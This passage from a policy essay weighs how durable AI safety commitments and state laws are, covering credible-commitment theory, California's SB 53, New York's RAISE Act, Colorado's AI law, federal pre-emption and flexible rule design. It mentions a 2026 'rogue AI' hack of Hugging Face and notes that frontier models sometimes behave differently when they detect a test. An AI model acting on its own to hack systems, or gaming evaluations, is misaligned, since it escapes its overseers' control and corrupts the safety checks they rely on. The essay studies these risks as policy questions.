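A second body of theory concerns why anyone should believe a promise from someone powerful enough to break it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied the English Crown. In the early seventeenth century, the Crown often forced its subjects to lend it money and repaid them late. After the revolution of 1688, it needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented the people who had money to lend, so it had reason to refuse. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years, which North and Weingast take as a sign that lenders now trusted the government to repay.

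They argue that reputation alone often fails when a ruler is under pressure. A standard formula from game theory shows why. Suppose breaking a promise brings a one-time gain *G*, while keeping it preserves trust worth *v* in each later year. If δ is the weight a company gives to next year compared with this year, it gains by keeping its promise only when:

G < v × δ / (1 − δ)

Suppose trust is worth €10 million a year and breaking the promise would bring €50 million. A patient company with δ = 0.9 values the future trust at €90 million and keeps its promise. A company that fears for its survival might have δ = 0.5. It values the same trust at only €10 million, so it breaks the promise.

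For AI companies, the pressure comes from rivals, and that pressure was Anthropic's main reason for removing its pause commitment. The theory therefore predicts that voluntary promises will be weakest when a powerful new model makes them most important. Anthropic's six-week training delay in late 2026 shows that companies sometimes hold back anyway, but Anthropic itself chose how long to wait.

Requiring several institutions to agree to a change protects a rule only if at least one of them wants to keep it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that such a requirement makes a government's promises more credible only under some party structures. For the Digital Omnibus on AI to delay the high-risk duties, the Commission, Parliament and the Council all had to agree, and they did so in about eight months because all three wanted a delay. But the registration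 duty survived when Parliament and the Council disagreed with the Commission about dropping it.

### Three state laws

| Law | Legislature passed it | First planned start | What lawmakers changed before it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | June 2025 | 90 days after signing, or March 2026 | Start moved to 1 January 2027; lower fines; no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
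| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Start moved to 30 June 2026; a narrower law then replaced it |

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. A developer may revise its framework but must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. As of December 2026, the state does not appear to have announced any.

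Most of the fighting over SB 53 took place before it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects if they report dangers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger while doing other work may not qualify.

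SB 53 was too narrow to cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the Act, a developer must report an incident as a loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the narrower scope a mistake.

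OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). This could be policy feedback, because a company that already meets a rule loses little from keeping it and gains if its rivals must comply too. OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to repair, which may explain the request better. In early December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). This is clearer evidence of feedback, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 and is now campaigning for stronger rules.

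A weak law can therefore be a first step. Social Security was also fragile at first, because workers paid the tax for years before anyone was due a monthly pension. Congress brought the payments forward in 1939 and made the programme more generous in 1950. But SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, and nobody has yet seriously threatened to repeal it, so its survival is modest evidence that it will last.

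New York's RAISE Act ended up much closer to California's SB 53 than the legislature had intended. The 2025 bill banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and created an oversight office. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

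Colorado's 2024 AI law covered far more companies than SB 53. It required companies that make or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers and lenders had to assess their systems' effects, among other duties. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the law's start by five months, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The privacy group EPIC objected that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

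Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law, but lawmakers replaced it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but they can't explain the first postponement, which came months before either was filed.

### Can the federal government override these laws?

Under federal pre-emption, federal law displaces state law. Congress can do this by passing a statute, but it had not passed one for AI by December 2026. The Trump administration has tried other routes. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft statement arguing that federal rules already override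 laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

EPIC argues that neither a president nor the commission can cancel state laws this way. Broadband Breakfast's account of late November lists no court ruling on this. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the executive order, so the order did not stop every state. It could still discourage others, because a small state may decide that a new AI law isn't worth a lawsuit or losing federal money.

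Members of Congress have tried to trade pre-emption of state laws for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, leading developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

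The same two members also sponsor the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what California and New York require. On 19 November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which a state could keep a law that protects people more than the federal one. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could still require a report within 24.

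A federal floor would help protect strong state laws, while a ceiling could override them even if no state repealed its law. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That improves the chances of a floor, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal standard.

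### Start dates and exemptions

Lawmakers in both Colorado and the EU moved fixed start dates, even though a fixed date looks like a firm commitment. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how sensible decisions can produce this result. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, but would build dams to protect any houses built there. People who expect the dams build houses, and the government then builds the dams. Everyone would have been better off if the government had ruled out the dams in advance or banned the houses.

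Companies that expect a postponement have less reason to prepare. If few are ready as the deadline approaches, postponing it looks responsible, but doing so leads companies to expect another delay. The missing standards explain much of the AI Act's delay on their own, but this theory suggests that a second postponement would be easier to get than the first.

Making the start date depend on standards would probably be worse, because whoever controls the standards would then control the date. A better option is to keep the date fixed and say in the original law what happens if standards are late. For example, the duties could start without fines, or the Commission could be required to publish its own specifications by a set day. Lawmakers could still amend the law, but they could no longer argue that they had no other way to deal with missing standards.

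A short wait before a rule takes effect may also help it last. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which left almost no time to reopen it. The short wait was feasible because most large developers already had a safety framework. A long wait does not always lead to delay, however. The GDPR took effect on schedule after two years.

Grandfathering makes a law easier to pass, since companies object less to rules that exempt their existing products. But it can also leave the law with fewer defenders. Airlines that had paid to adapt to deregulation would have lost from a reversal, while the maker of an exempt hiring tool has invested nothing in compliance. The maker may still defend the rule, along with its own exemption, because the rule burdens newer competitors. An end date for the exemption, like the AI Act's 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities, would limit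 this advantage.

### Standards, regulators and budgets

Laws that leave the details for later give opponents a second chance to weaken them. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to prevent another financial crisis, but left much of its content for regulators to write. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer attribute the slow pace to lobbying. Hundreds of companies and trade groups reported lobbying on the Act in early 2011 alone.

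California avoided this problem by having companies write the details themselves, but this gives them a reason to make weaker commitments. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund note. A developer can therefore put its cautious promises in the document the state enforces and its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. An outside standard removes the incentive to weaken commitments, provided a public body has to write one when the usual writers are late.

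A central regulator can act quickly, as the AI Office did when it sent its first formal requests within weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. Dodd-Frank, by contrast, divided the work among several agencies, which then fought over their roles. But when there is only one regulator, its failure can undermine all oversight. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and notes that no one failure can undermine oversight everywhere when many US states supervise the software used in criminal sentencing. Similarly, California's law kept working after Colorado retreated.

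The GDPR gets some of both advantages by letting other national authorities have the lead authority overruled, as they did in the Facebook case. The AI Act gives national authorities no such power over the AI Office.

A legislature can weaken a law without amending it by refusing to pay for enforcement. Republicans in Congress did this to several of the agencies responsible for Dodd-Frank, and few voters noticed. Congress had protected one agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by funding it through the central bank instead of the yearly budget. That helped for over a decade, until Congress cut the bureau's funding limit by almost half in 2025. Secure funding makes cuts more visible and harder to carry out, but still possible. The AI Office has no such protection, because its money comes from the EU's ordinary budget.

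### Lawsuits, audits and published reasons

If individuals can sue, a rule doesn't depend entirely on a willing regulator. The GDPR lets people sue companies and lets non-profits act for them, which has given the law defenders with money, experience and a reason to keep using it. Colorado's 2024 law left enforcement to the attorney general alone, so rejected job applicants could not sue under it, though they were among those with the most to gain from the law.

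However, companies fight harder against laws that expose them to lawsuits. California's lawmakers gave up liability provisions before SB 53 passed, according to Winshell. *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) recommends judging a policy by whether it will build supporters as well as whether it can pass. A right to sue may make it harder to achieve both. It also suits some harms better than others. Someone wrongly refused by a bank's software can sue, but nobody can sue over a disaster that a careless company narrowly avoided.

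Outside audits give the public information that a company might prefer to keep private. Rost uses a common three-part definition of accountability, in which somebody can see what a company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. An audit mainly provides the first part. The auditors in the White House Accord report to the company's own board, so the other two are largely missing. Auditors could in time come to defend a rule, since they earn money from it, but they may also hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor and receiving the report directly.

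SB 53's duty to publish reasons for changing a framework is easy for companies to meet and probably has only a small effect. Anthropic already published its changes in May 2025, when it relaxed a security requirement days before having to meet it, and critics could object only afterwards. Under SB 53, a developer could do the same and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Lawmakers could strengthen the duty by requiring notice before a change takes effect, with an exception for urgent changes that make a model safer.

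### Which parts of a rule should stay flexible?

The case for flexibility in AI rules is strong. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53's first year, describes an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. Lawmakers can use the resulting evidence to write later laws.

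Fixed definitions also encourage companies to look for ways around them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes ways to follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could add a person who nominally approves every decision, then argue that its software has no autonomy and so the Act does not cover it. That person might accept whatever the software recommends. The paper compares this with Chrysler, which designed a 2001 car so that US regulators would count it as a light truck and apply easier environmental rules. Some estimates put the cost of making an AI system comply as high as €400,000, which gives companies a clear reason to look for such gaps.

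Still, a rule can be flexible without letting a company decide later. Kydland and Prescott's argument allows for rules that respond to events, as long as the response is set out in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something like this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

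An AI safety law could make a similar division. The statute would fix who must comply, when the duties start, what companies must report, who can punish violations and how the rule can change. It would leave compute thresholds, test methods and lists of dangerous capabilities open to regular updates. Someone other than the regulated company should make those updates, and a company that wants to loosen a safeguard should have to say beforehand what evidence would justify doing so.

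The definition of a reportable incident should also be flexible, as SB 53 shows. Its requirement for death or injury looked reasonable to many lawmakers in 2025 but excluded a major incident within a year. Under the law, a state department is to recommend updates to some of the definitions every year, but the legislature must pass a new law to adopt them. A regulator with the power to add new types of incident could have responded within weeks.

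The FDA's method would be harder to apply to the most advanced AI models. Rost notes that the agency's staff can still assess most of the devices they approve, which do one narrow job, whereas frontier models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. A regulator might not be able to tell whether a proposed new safety test is good enough, but it could still check whether the company ran the test it had promised before releasing the model.
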